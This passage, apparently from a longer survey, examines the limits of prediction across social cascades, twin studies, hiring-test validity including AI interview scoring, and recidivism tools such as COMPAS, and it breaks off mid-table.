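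The experiment shows that social influence can make outcomes unpredictable, but not how much it does so in people's lives. The songs competed for the same listeners, who could see a public score. School grades probably depend much less on that kind of feedback. Careers may be more like the song market if one good job makes the next one easier to get. Salganik, Dodds and Watts also warn that their website differed from a real music market, where they expect marketing and media attention to strengthen social influence.

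### Chance in the spread of a post

In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) looked for the same kind of limit in a real network. They collected 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015 that linked to popular websites, and predicted how many times other users would share each post. They trained their models on the first three weeks of posts and made predictions for the last week.

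Features of the content alone gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to almost 0.2. The best model reached 0.48 on posts for which every feature was available. The average number of shares of the user's earlier posts predicted almost as well by itself as all the features together.

Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining error is random. The evidence is suggestive, but the models may all lack the same information, which was also possible when the Challenge teams' models agreed. The researchers therefore also simulated a network in which they knew everything except the random draws.

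The simulated network had seven million users. Each time someone shared a post, it had a fixed chance of spreading to each of that person's contacts. A post's quality was the average number of new people each sharer passed it on to. For each combination of starting user and quality, the researchers ran the process 1,000 times, and the differences between those runs were due to chance alone. The highest possible R² was then

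R² = 1 − (average variance between identical runs) / (variance across all runs)

This ceiling was 0.93 when every post had the same quality, set to match the average spread of real Twitter posts. Posts then differed only in which user started them, and knowing that user explained nearly all the variation in spread. When quality varied by just 15% around its average, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew the exact quality of each post.

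This is surprising, because a known difference between cases usually makes prediction easier. In the earlier example of invented risk groups, the ceiling was higher when the risks were further apart. But better posts are also much more subject to chance. Suppose each sharer passes the post to a random number of others, drawn from a Poisson distribution with average m. The average final size is then 1/(1 − m) and the variance is m/(1 − m)³. With m at 0.2, a post reaches 1.25 people on average, counting its author, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. With m at 0.8, it reaches 5 people on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A few highly contagious posts can therefore produce most of the total variance, and nobody can predict which of them will spread widely.

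Martin and colleagues also tested what happens when a forecaster has only a noisy estimate of quality. As the error in the estimate rose from 20% to 30% of the true value, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6. However, they describe all the posts in this test as having the same true quality, so a forecaster who knew that could ignore the estimates without losing accuracy. The fall is better read as the accuracy lost by trusting noisy measurements. When quality does vary, measuring it badly also lowers the best accuracy any forecaster could reach with those measurements, as the survey's coarse question about closeness did in Hennessey's case.

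The researchers conclude that realistic limits are not far from the 0.48 they achieved. That may be right, but nobody can observe the quality of a real post, so nobody knows how much quality varies or which simulated ceiling applies. For births, Sivak and colleagues could base their simulation of chance on medical data. The Twitter simulations had no comparable measurements of how much quality varies, so they show only how low the ceiling could be.

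### Identical twins and the "gloomy prospect"

Comparing identical twins is close to observing the same life twice, because they have almost exactly the same genes and usually grow up in the same home. Behavioural geneticists use the term "nonshared environment" for whatever makes them differ. The name is misleading, because it covers random biological processes and measurement error as well as experiences.

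Twin data can put a ceiling on how well a model could predict an outcome from what twins share. Suppose each twin's outcome is the sum of a shared part and a separate part that is unrelated between the twins. The correlation between twins' outcomes then equals the shared part's proportion of the total variance. If the correlation is 0.5, a model with complete data on their genes and shared upbringing could reach an R² of at most 0.5. Data on what happened to each twin separately could raise that ceiling.

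In *Nonshared environment*, Plomin (2024) writes that the nonshared part makes up at least half of the variance in mental health problems. In 1987, he and Denise Daniels raised the "gloomy prospect" that the experiences that matter might be "unsystematic, idiosyncratic, or serendipitous events". They still recommended looking first for systematic causes, such as parents treating their children differently, or different friends and teachers. After three decades of research, the causes of this kind that researchers have measured explain only about 1–2% of the variance. In a study of 4,000 twin pairs, parents' ratings of many aspects of the twins' environments from preschool to adolescence predicted 0.2% of the nonshared variance in behaviour problems at age 21.

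Major events do not seem to explain the remaining unpredictability. Plomin cites a study of identical twin pairs in which only one twin had suffered from major depression. When interviewed, only one pair traced the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident in adolescence. So even if Bella's family is right about what caused the error in her case, that may not be the typical source of error.

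The two remaining explanations are a very large number of small influences and random variation inside the body. The best evidence for the second comes from animals. In one experiment, genetically identical fish reared alone in identical tanks swam at different speeds on their first day, and those differences predicted their speeds ten weeks later.

The argument has weaknesses. Measurement error counts as part of the nonshared environment, so the figure of one half overstates the role of real environmental differences. If 20% of the variance in a questionnaire score is noise, only 30 of the 50 percentage points reflect anything that happened to the twins. The failure to find causes is also weak evidence that none exist. Plomin notes that common disorders depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, and that environmental influences could be just as numerous and harder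 to find. A twin study of school abilities, *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities*, treats chance as the null hypothesis and warns that chance "might only be a label for our current ignorance".

The estimates also do not apply to other outcomes. Plomin limits his argument to mental health and says the picture for cognitive abilities is more complex, so we can't assume that half of the variance in grades, job performance or arrests is nonshared.

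In studies of adult personality, nonshared effects correlate at about 0.5 over five years, so some of them last. A difference that nobody could have predicted at birth can therefore help predict later outcomes once someone has measured it. Old grades may predict new ones so well partly because they reflect the lasting effects of a student's past luck.

### Counting luck

Sociologists have only recently begun to study luck as a cause in its own right. The review article *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course* (Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2026) connects three bodies of work. In the first, theorists increasingly agree that luck may matter a great deal. In the second, which is still young, researchers find that life outcomes are hard to predict and suggest unexpected events as a likely cause. The third is much larger and provides thousands of estimates of how random events change people's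 lives.

Combining the two kinds of study is useful because prediction studies measure how much error remains but cannot identify its cause, while event studies measure the effect of one event but not its share of the total error. The calculation about parents' deaths used both the effect of a death and the frequency of such deaths. Extending it to all the error would require the same two numbers for every important kind of event, and a way to account for events that occur together.

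It would also require knowing whether the effects of luck fade or grow. Van de Rijt (2025), in the talk *Luck and Success in Millions of Life Courses*, described research on this question that uses survey data on thousands of Americans and register data on millions of Swedes. The researchers pair people who had led similar lives until one of them was lucky or unlucky, and then compare their incomes, which provides a comparison that interviews lack. If the gap widens over time, the effects of luck grow in careers as they did in the song downloads.

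*Unequal Luck*, a study of educational inequality, takes a quicker approach and uses the variance a model cannot explain as an indirect indicator of luck. But unexplained variance also comes from missing features, recording mistakes and learning error. On the demography site N-IUSSP, *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?* calls mortality "a highly stochastic process" that people's sociodemographic characteristics do not determine. Yet hospital records improved life2vec's predictions of death, so some of what seems like luck when a model uses only social data is due to illness that a hospital has already recorded.

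## Validation studies of hiring: how well job performance can be predicted

Psychologists have compared scores on hiring tests with how well people do the job for about a century. They have also measured the random error in supervisors' ratings, the usual record of job performance. Together, these studies give a rough estimate of how much of the error in predicting job performance comes from noise in the ratings, and how much comes from chance, missing features and poor models combined.

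### Validating a test

To validate a hiring test, researchers give it to a group of people, measure how well they do the job, and calculate the correlation between their scores and their performance. This correlation, r, is the test's validity. It is 0 if scores and performance have no straight-line relationship and 1 if the scores predict performance perfectly. Squaring it gives the R² of the best straight-line prediction.

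SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychologists, distinguishes two designs for validation studies. In a predictive study, applicants take the test, the employer hires some of them, and researchers measure their performance later. In a concurrent study, current employees take the test, and researchers compare their scores with their job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 80% of validation studies are concurrent. Concurrent studies are quicker, but they test forecasting less well because they measure scores and performance at about the same time. Current employees may also try less hard than applicants, and they have less reason to fake their answers.

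Neither design shows how the rejected applicants would have performed, which causes a problem called range restriction. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.42 among all applicants, and an employer hires the half with the highest scores. Scores vary less among the people hired than among all applicants, so the correlation between score and job performance falls to 0.27. Reporting 0.27 would understate how well the test predicts performance among all applicants.

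A standard formula reverses the effect when the employer hired on the test alone:

corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired. In the example, U is 1.66, and the formula turns 0.27 back into 0.42. Researchers accept the formula but disagree about what value of U to use in a concurrent study, where no applicants took the test.

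### The 1998 and 2022 estimates

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of validity research has more than 6,500 citations. Sackett and three colleagues revised its estimates in 2022. Both sets of estimates correct for random error in the performance measure, and they differ mainly in how they correct for range restriction. The last column gives the range that contains the middle 80% of settings. The upper end of each range is based on the assumption that the range is symmetrical.

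| Selection method | 1998 | 2022 | Middle 80% of settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview (same job-related questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored by what predicted performance before | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
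| Cognitive test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

Earlier researchers had usually taken the average range restriction from the few studies that reported it, most of them predictive, and applied it to every study. Sackett and colleagues argued that this overcorrects concurrent studies, which test existing staff, because employers had almost never hired those staff on the test in question. Suppose an employer hired the top half of applicants on an interview, and interview scores correlate at 0.5 with a cognitive test that the staff take later. The standard deviation of the test scores would be only about 8% smaller among staff than among applicants. When nobody knows how the employer chose its staff, Sackett and colleagues prefer to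 make no correction and accept that the result may be slightly too low.

The variation between settings matters as much as the averages. Sackett and colleagues say that the validity of structured interviews is better described as "0.42, plus or minus 0.24". Unstructured interviews have a validity below zero in about one setting in ten. Part of the variation arises because tests with the same name differ greatly in design and quality, and because employers mean different things by performance.

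An employer therefore can't assume that its own interview has a validity of 0.42. A local study may give only a rough estimate. With 100 workers and an observed correlation of 0.32, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.49, nearly as wide as the range in the table.

Combining methods improves prediction. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every combination of up to five common methods. The mean validity was 0.51 on the older values and 0.47 on the revised ones, so the revision lowered the validity of combinations much less than that of some single tests. The best weighting of six methods reached 0.66 on the older values and 0.61 on the revised ones. Removing the cognitive test lowered the older figure to 0.46, but the revised figure only to 0.56.

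This also matters for fairness because cognitive tests have the largest average score gap between Black and white people of the methods compared. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) concludes that the debate about balancing validity and diversity should shift from cognitive tests to other methods. A real system could predict performance less well than the composite figures, which come from a table of average correlations rather than from following workers whom an employer chose with all six methods.

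### Whether the revision undercorrects

Several psychologists think the revision went too far. The first published critique, *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023), focused on conditions in which range restriction has a large effect even in concurrent studies. In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) object to treating all tests alike, because earlier research found that the standard deviation of workers' scores was around 90% of applicants' on personality tests but around 70% on cognitive tests. They also point out that a concurrent study has no applicant scores by definition, so correcting only when there is good applicant data would mean almost never correcting. They would estimate the applicants' standard deviation from national figures, reduced by about 10% because the applicants for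 any one job vary a little less.

The critics also point to evidence that range restriction affects the two designs equally. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites a large review of clerical jobs in which the average observed validity of cognitive tests was 0.23 in predictive studies and 0.21 in concurrent ones. If range restriction were much milder among current staff, the concurrent studies should have found higher correlations. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett and colleagues dispute this inference, partly because researchers, themselves included, have used the terms for the two designs loosely. Test-takers' motivation and faking also differ between the designs, so similar correlations do not prove similar range restriction.

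Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers select for ability even without a test, through educational requirements and interviews, and that people move towards jobs that suit their abilities. Screening through education and interviews does restrict the range of ability among those hired. But if people sort themselves before they apply, the applicants for a given job already vary less in ability than the whole workforce. Correcting to the workforce's spread would overstate how well a test predicts their performance.

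The next table shows how the 2022 estimate for cognitive tests, 0.31, changes under different degrees of restriction. Hunter's original figure for restriction in the main data set was 67%, which becomes about 75% if the workforce's spread is reduced by 10%. The last column uses a newer formula for staff whom the employer selected by something other than the test. This formula makes a larger correction because such selection narrows the range of real ability more than the range of test scores, which also contain random error. The calculation assumes that the test has a reliability of 0.90 among applicants.

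| Workers' standard deviation, as a share of applicants' | Validity, direct selection | Validity, indirect selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (no restriction) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 67% | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The critics' assumptions can bring the estimate almost back to the 1998 value of 0.51, but they are demanding. Even if an employer hired only one applicant in ten, its selection method would have to correlate at about 0.8 with the cognitive test to shrink the standard deviation of test scores among hires to 67% of that among applicants. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), another reply from Sackett's side, argues that such heavy restriction is uncommon and that leaving out the correction causes only a modest underestimate.

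Estimates from newer data are lower under either approach. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. If the standard deviation of workers' scores is 70% of that of applicants' scores, as the critics argue, the corrected correlation would be about 0.29 or 0.32, depending on the formula. To explain the decline, Sackett and colleagues suggest that manufacturing jobs have become rarer and teamwork more important. Cucina and Hayes find the decline puzzling because jobs have also become more complex, and cognitive tests have usually predicted performance better in complex jobs.

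*In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) continues the argument by defending the use of these tests in hiring and admissions. *The need for considered estimation versus conservative estimation* (2025) recommends making thoughtful corrections for every method and showing how the results change with the assumptions. That seems sensible, because nobody can now find out how employers chose their staff in most of the old studies.

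### From a correlation to a decision

A validity of 0.42 is hard to interpret by itself. One way to make it concrete is to pick two applicants at random and ask how often the one with the higher score would be the better performer. If scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), the answer is

probability = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

To see why, let S be the difference between the two applicants' scores and P the difference in their performance, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between S and P is also r, so P = rS + √(1 − r²)E, where E is a standard normal variable independent of S. On a plot of S against E, the points form a round cloud, so the probability of landing in a wedge with its tip at the centre depends only on the wedge's angle. The higher scorer is the better performer when S and P have the same sign, which happens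 in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing their combined angle by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

The result is 50% with no validity and 64% at r = 0.42. The table also shows what happens when an employer hires the top tenth of scorers from a large pool.

| Method | Validity | R² | Higher scorer is the better performer | Top-tenth scorers who outperform the average applicant |
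| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.04 | 56% | 63% |
| Cognitive test | 0.31 | 0.10 | 60% | 71% |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% | 79% |
| Average composite | 0.47 | 0.22 | 66% | 82% |
| Best six-method composite | 0.61 | 0.37 | 71% | 90% |

The dispute over cognitive tests looks smaller when measured by the chance of ranking two applicants correctly. That chance is 60% if the tests' validity is 0.31 and 66% if it is 0.49.

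The R² of 0.18 for structured interviews is close to the 0.19 that the best Fragile Families model reached for school grades. This comparison makes the interviews look better than they are, because the 0.18 comes from a correlation of 0.42, which is an estimate of how well interviews would predict job performance if it were measured without random error. For the ratings that supervisors actually gave, the average correlation is 0.32 and the R² is about 0.10.

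Weak prediction can still be valuable to an employer that hires many people. Hiring the tenth of applicants who score highest on a structured interview would raise the average performance of new staff by about 0.74 standard deviations compared with hiring at random. About one in five of those hired would still perform below the average applicant, and many rejected applicants would have done better than them.

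Choosing between finalists is often harder than choosing between two random applicants, because finalists tend to have similar scores. If two people's interview scores differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, the higher scorer performs better only 53% of the time.

### The limit set by noisy ratings

Supervisors disagree about how well the same person is doing, and this puts a limit on how well any test can match their ratings. Write one supervisor's rating as

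rating = T + error

A supervisor's rating of a worker is the sum of T, the part on which supervisors would agree, and an error, which is that supervisor's own deviation and is unrelated to T. Interrater reliability is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers. If their errors are independent and equally large, it equals the share of the variance in ratings that comes from T.

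Now take any test score S that is unrelated to the supervisor's error. The only link between S and the rating is then through T, so

correlation(S, rating) = correlation(S, T) × √reliability

The correlation between S and T cannot exceed 1, so the observed validity cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. To correct for noise in the ratings, researchers divide the observed validity by that square root, which gives an estimate of the correlation between S and T.

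*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) put the reliability of supervisors' overall ratings at 0.52, which limits the correlation between any predictor and those ratings to 0.72. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, combined 132 samples using a method that prevents a few very large studies from dominating the average. Their estimate is 0.65, which raises the limit to 0.81. They advise against using a single figure for all jobs, because reliability was 0.57 for managers (a limit of 0.75) and 0.68 for other workers (a limit of 0.82).

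The pairwise formula implies that two supervisors comparing the same two randomly chosen workers would agree on the better one about 73% of the time if reliability is 0.65, and 67% of the time if the older reliability figure is used.

Higher reliability also means a smaller correction. The 2022 estimates assumed a reliability of 0.60, and using 0.65 instead would lower the estimated validity of structured interviews from 0.42 to about 0.40. The change is larger for assessment centres, which use simulated tasks to assess candidates, usually for management jobs. Sackett and colleagues had raised their estimated validity from 0.29 to 0.33 because early results from the same project put the reliability of managers' ratings at 0.46. The published reliability of 0.57 lowers that estimate to about 0.30.

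These figures roughly divide the variance in one supervisor's ratings into three parts. With a reliability of 0.65, about 35% is disagreement between supervisors. A typical structured interview accounts for about 10%. The other 55% is differences between workers that supervisors agree on but the interview did not predict. Noisy ratings are therefore an important source of error, but not the main reason interviews predict performance poorly. Events after hiring, facts the interview missed and poor scoring could all contribute to the 55%, and validity studies cannot separate them.

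### Why ratings are not the same as performance

The limit applies to how well a prediction can match one supervisor's rating, not how well it can match a worker's actual performance. Employers can raise the limit by measuring performance better. If two supervisors rate each worker independently, the average of their ratings has a reliability of 0.79, and the limit is 0.89. Objective records also help, though they contain some noise. Sackett and colleagues describe a study of supermarket cashiers in which the number of items processed per minute had a reliability of 0.80 over one week and 0.95 over four.

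A score can even exceed the limit if the manager who interviews an applicant later rates the same person's work, because personal liking can raise both the interview score and the rating. The test is then related to the supervisor's error, which the derivation assumed it was not. Prejudices that supervisors share are a more serious problem, because they count as part of T. They make the ratings look reliable and, like uneven policing in arrest records, can make a biased test look more valid.

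Cucina and Hayes use hands-on tests, in which workers carry out set tasks while an observer scores them, to show how much the correlation between cognitive tests and job performance depends on the measure of performance. In one collection of studies, cognitive tests correlated at 0.49 with hands-on performance but only at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. Both figures are corrected for noise in the outcome but not for range restriction. In a large US Army project, cognitive tests correlated at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency and at 0.15 with a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers. These two figures are corrected for range restriction only.

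Ratings and hands-on tests are both legitimate measures of job performance, and the higher correlations do not show that hands-on tests are the right one to use. The Army's proficiency measure included written tests of job knowledge, which people who do well on cognitive tests would be likely to pass. Sackett and colleagues argue that hands-on tests capture what people can do while someone is watching, whereas ratings also reflect how much effort they make over months. Cucina and Hayes reply that proficiency is important in itself and that participants may not try their hardest in a research study. Because the two measures define different prediction tasks, a selection test can predict one well and the other poorly.

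### AI interview scores and later performance

Sackett and colleagues report that many readers asked how the older methods compare with games, automated video interviews and software that scores essays. In 2023 they were still waiting for enough evidence to make the comparison.

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on automated interviews. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, which developed the interviews. Applicants recorded answers to structured questions, and software transcribed the recordings. Thirty trained evaluators had rated thousands of such answers on 15 competencies, such as problem solving and dependability. The researchers trained a model to predict these ratings from the transcripts, without using tone of voice or facial expressions.

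The model's scores correlated at 0.66 with the human ratings. The ratings had a reliability of about 0.66, which limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.81, so the model reproduced the evaluators' judgement quite well. It predicted job performance much less well, with an average correlation of 0.24 across samples totalling 1,124 people from five employers. The correlation ranged from 0.20 for maintenance workers to 0.27 for call centre workers.

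A correlation of 0.24 is about what to expect from software that imitates human interviewers well but imperfectly. If the software's scores were related to performance only through the human judgements they imitate, and those judgements had the usual uncorrected validity of 0.32, the expected correlation would be 0.66 × 0.32 = 0.21. A model that learns from many evaluators might do slightly better by averaging out some of their individual errors.

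Liff and colleagues describe 0.24 as lower than the 0.32 for human-rated interviews but in a comparable range. The two figures come from different jobs, and no person rated the interviews in the five samples, so the study does not show whether people would have done better. The 95% confidence interval for 0.24, which accounts only for sampling error, is roughly 0.18 to 0.30. The researchers knew too little about how the employers had used the scores to correct for range restriction or noise in the performance measures, so the true validity among applicants may be higher. Taken at face value, 0.24 means that if two candidates were picked at random, the one with the higher score would have the better performance record 58% of the time.

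These scores come from a 2019 language model, and current models interpret interview answers far better. They may also predict performance better, but only if the answers contain useful information that the older software did not capture. No comparable public estimate seems to exist for current language models, résumé scoring or games. Vendors advertise large gains, such as the "99.2% Increase in Predictive Power" in Criteria's *Investment Firm Achieves Faster, Fairer Hiring with Async Video Interviewing*, but a percentage increase means little without the starting value.

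### AI interviewers and staff retention

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that tested AI as an interviewer and followed applicants into the job. A recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for call centre jobs in the Philippines to be interviewed by a human recruiter, by an AI voice agent, or by whichever of the two they chose. In every group, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and used them, along with a standardised test, to make the hiring decisions.

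AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%, according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted in *AI-led job interviews* (2025). All three outcomes are measured as shares of all applicants. Since starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same proportion, new staff were about as likely to stay for 30 days with AI-led interviews as without them (1.17/1.18 = 0.99).

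That is still a useful result, because hiring more people from the same pool could have lowered the quality of new staff. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* reports no significant difference in how often the employer dismissed people. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel also find no decline in productivity. They suggest that AI interviews were more consistent and drew out more information relevant to hiring. If so, recruiters had better information on which to base their predictions. The experiment does not show how accurately an AI score would have predicted who stayed or worked well.

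### Studies that only reproduce human judgements

Much of the other research on AI scoring compares the scores with something other than job performance. In *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave transcripts of interviews for entry-level jobs scores similar to those of expert human evaluators, though their advice to candidates was often vague. Both models are now far out of date, and a newer one might agree with the experts more closely. But close agreement would show only that the model could replace the experts, not that either could identify good workers.

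Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, tried to use software to infer personality from 1,073 mock interviews. According to Liff and colleagues, the software was about twice as accurate at predicting interviewers' ratings of people's personality as at predicting people's descriptions of themselves. Either prediction could be useful in hiring, but neither measures job performance.

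*Better job application systems* (2025) describes a prototype that estimates general mental ability from recorded interviews and treats it as an indicator of job performance. Each step loses information. Suppose the estimate correlated at 0.6 with a cognitive test, and the test had a validity of 0.22. If the estimate predicted performance only through ability, its validity would be 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.13, and the higher scorer of two random candidates would be the better performer 54% of the time.

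In a field experiment, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to recorded audio or video interviews, live online interviews or a control group. Both recruiters and AI assessed the interviews. The experiment can show whether the format or the assessor changes an applicant's score, but finding out which assessor is right requires data on how people perform once hired.

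*Exploring a New Competency Modeling Process with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an inexpensive way to use such records. An organisation would set aside some interviews with employees whose performance it already knows, have a language model score them, and check whether the scores separate high performers from low ones. This tests the scores against performance instead of opinions about the interview. The design is concurrent, so it has weaknesses that psychologists have argued over since 2022. The organisation had already chosen these people, and they were not competing for a job when they answered. For a stronger test, an employer could score all its applicants, hide the scores from the people making the hiring decisions, and compare the scores with the hires' performance a year later.

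## Tests of recidivism prediction: people, simple rules and complex models

Recidivism tools rank people for courts and prisons, much as selection tests rank applicants for employers. Researchers check the recidivism tools against records of new arrests, convictions or prison terms instead of a supervisor's opinion. Since 2018 researchers have compared these tools with untrained people, rules short enough to memorise, and dozens of entries in a US government forecasting contest, and have mostly found small differences in accuracy.

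### What COMPAS takes in and puts out

The most studied tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), owned by Equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, its core version uses 137 questions put to defendants after arrest, such as whether their parents ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. One model scores the risk of any new crime and another the risk of a violent one. Each score runs from 1 to 10, with 1–4 labelled low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. These decile scores rank a defendant against other people, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new crime.

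The figure of 137 overstates how much information the risk score uses. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that COMPAS asks about many circumstances that can change, such as work and drug use, but relatively few of the answers count towards the overall risk score.

In 2016 ProPublica examined the risk scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly scored as higher risk. Holsinger and colleagues reply that when a score predicts equally well for two groups with different arrest rates, the groups' error rates must differ. The dispute made the Broward records public, and they became the standard test data for the field.

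### Untrained people against COMPAS

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) randomly selected 1,000 of the Broward defendants. They asked about 400 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict which defendants would commit another crime within two years. Each participant read 50 short descriptions that gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and its severity, and adult and juvenile record. Participants earned $1, plus $5 if they got more than 65% right.

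The average participant was right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Pooling 20 participants' answers about each defendant gave 67%, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). A simple linear model that used only age and number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS. Because 48% of these defendants reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend is right 52% of the time, only 13 percentage points less than COMPAS. With 1,000 cases, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of the top few is unreliable.

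Holsinger and colleagues, several of whom worked for the US federal courts, thought the experiment had given lay people an unfair advantage. The descriptions contained almost only known risk factors, while real case files also cover housing, family, health and the victim's account, much of which is irrelevant or misleading. Participants were also told after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely find out. Even with this help, the average participant did significantly worse than COMPAS.

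### Feedback, base rates and richer information

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested these objections with 645 new participants. They asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and told only a randomly chosen group of participants whether each answer was right. They also tested predictions of violent rearrest in Broward, which is much rarer than rearrest overall, and added two other data sets with scores from the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised), a widely used checklist of ten risk factors.

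| Outcome in Broward County | Base rate | People, no feedback | People, with feedback | COMPAS | Predicting "no" for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any new arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 52% |
| New arrest for violence | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The first row repeats Dressel and Farid's result. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the facts the participants saw, and it reached 68%, slightly above COMPAS.

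COMPAS's 89% accuracy in the second row is exactly what anyone would get by predicting that nobody is violent. People without feedback did much worse because they overestimated the risk, even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate. Feedback corrected most of that error. The gap between COMPAS and people without feedback therefore mainly measures how well people judged the general level of risk, and is weak evidence of whether COMPAS can distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

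The LSI-R data are better evidence on that point. Some participants saw only age, sex and past arrests, while others also saw descriptions of all ten risk factors, including work and drinking. The extra facts neither improved nor worsened people's predictions, while the statistical models ranked defendants better. In the data set where 9% of probationers returned to prison, participants with the extra facts placed 58% of those who returned in the riskier half. LSI-R scores placed 74% there, and a logistic regression placed 80%.

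The tool had a smaller advantage in the second LSI-R data set, 62% against 57% for people. But that data set had only 311 cases, and about 90 of them reoffended, so a difference of five percentage points among the reoffenders is only four or five of them.

Lin and colleagues therefore show that a model can use information that people fail to use well. All the facts they added were relevant to risk, so they did not test the messy files that Holsinger and colleagues described. Their participants were lay people, not judges, although the paper cites earlier reviews in which statistical methods also beat professionals.

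### Wrongly flagged people when few reoffend

According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Equivant responded to Dressel and Farid by saying that COMPAS meets a standard for risk tools, an AUC of 0.70. An AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so an official can't use it to work out how many of the people flagged will go on to offend.

At Broward's rate, 110 of every 1,000 defendants will have a new arrest for violence. If scores follow a bell curve of the same width among those 110 and among the other 890, an AUC of 0.70 puts the centres of the two curves about 0.74 standard deviations apart. That distance determines how many people in each group fall on each side of any cut-off.

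| Share of violent rearrests the cut-off catches | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people with a violent rearrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22 | 50 | 30% |
| 50% | 55 | 204 | 21% |
| 80% | 88 | 480 | 15% |

At the 11% base rate, the tool wrongly flags nearly four people for each one it rightly flags when it is set to catch half of those who will be violent. With a base rate of 48% and the same AUC, catching half would mean flagging 240 people rightly and 119 wrongly out of every 1,000 assessed. Raising the AUC to 0.80 at the 11% base rate would still mean flagging 104 people wrongly and 55 rightly per 1,000.

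The LSI-R figures show a similar result and do not depend on assuming a bell curve. Of 1,000 probationers, about 90 returned to prison. The half rated riskiest included about 67 of them and 433 people who did not return. A random half would have included about 45 of those who returned.

### Short rules and points

A rule list is a series of if–then statements that anyone can apply by hand, so it is simpler to use than Dressel and Farid's two-feature model, which requires a calculator. Computer scientists fitted a rule list to the Broward data. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS.

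A points system is nearly as simple. Each feature adds a whole number of points, and a total above some threshold counts as high risk. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built one for Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. RisCanvi is a logistic regression with 43 features, and staff consider its risk levels when they advise judges on parole. An outside audit had recommended replacing it with gradient-boosted trees.

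The two researchers compared all three on 1,881 people released in 2019. The outcome was a new sentence served in prison, and 29% of the group received one within five years. They trained the new models on people released earlier, which makes this a more realistic test than randomly splitting people released in one period into training and test groups.

| Model | Missed, of those who returned | Wrongly flagged, of those who did not | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
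| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting that nobody returns | 100% | 0% | 71% | 50% |
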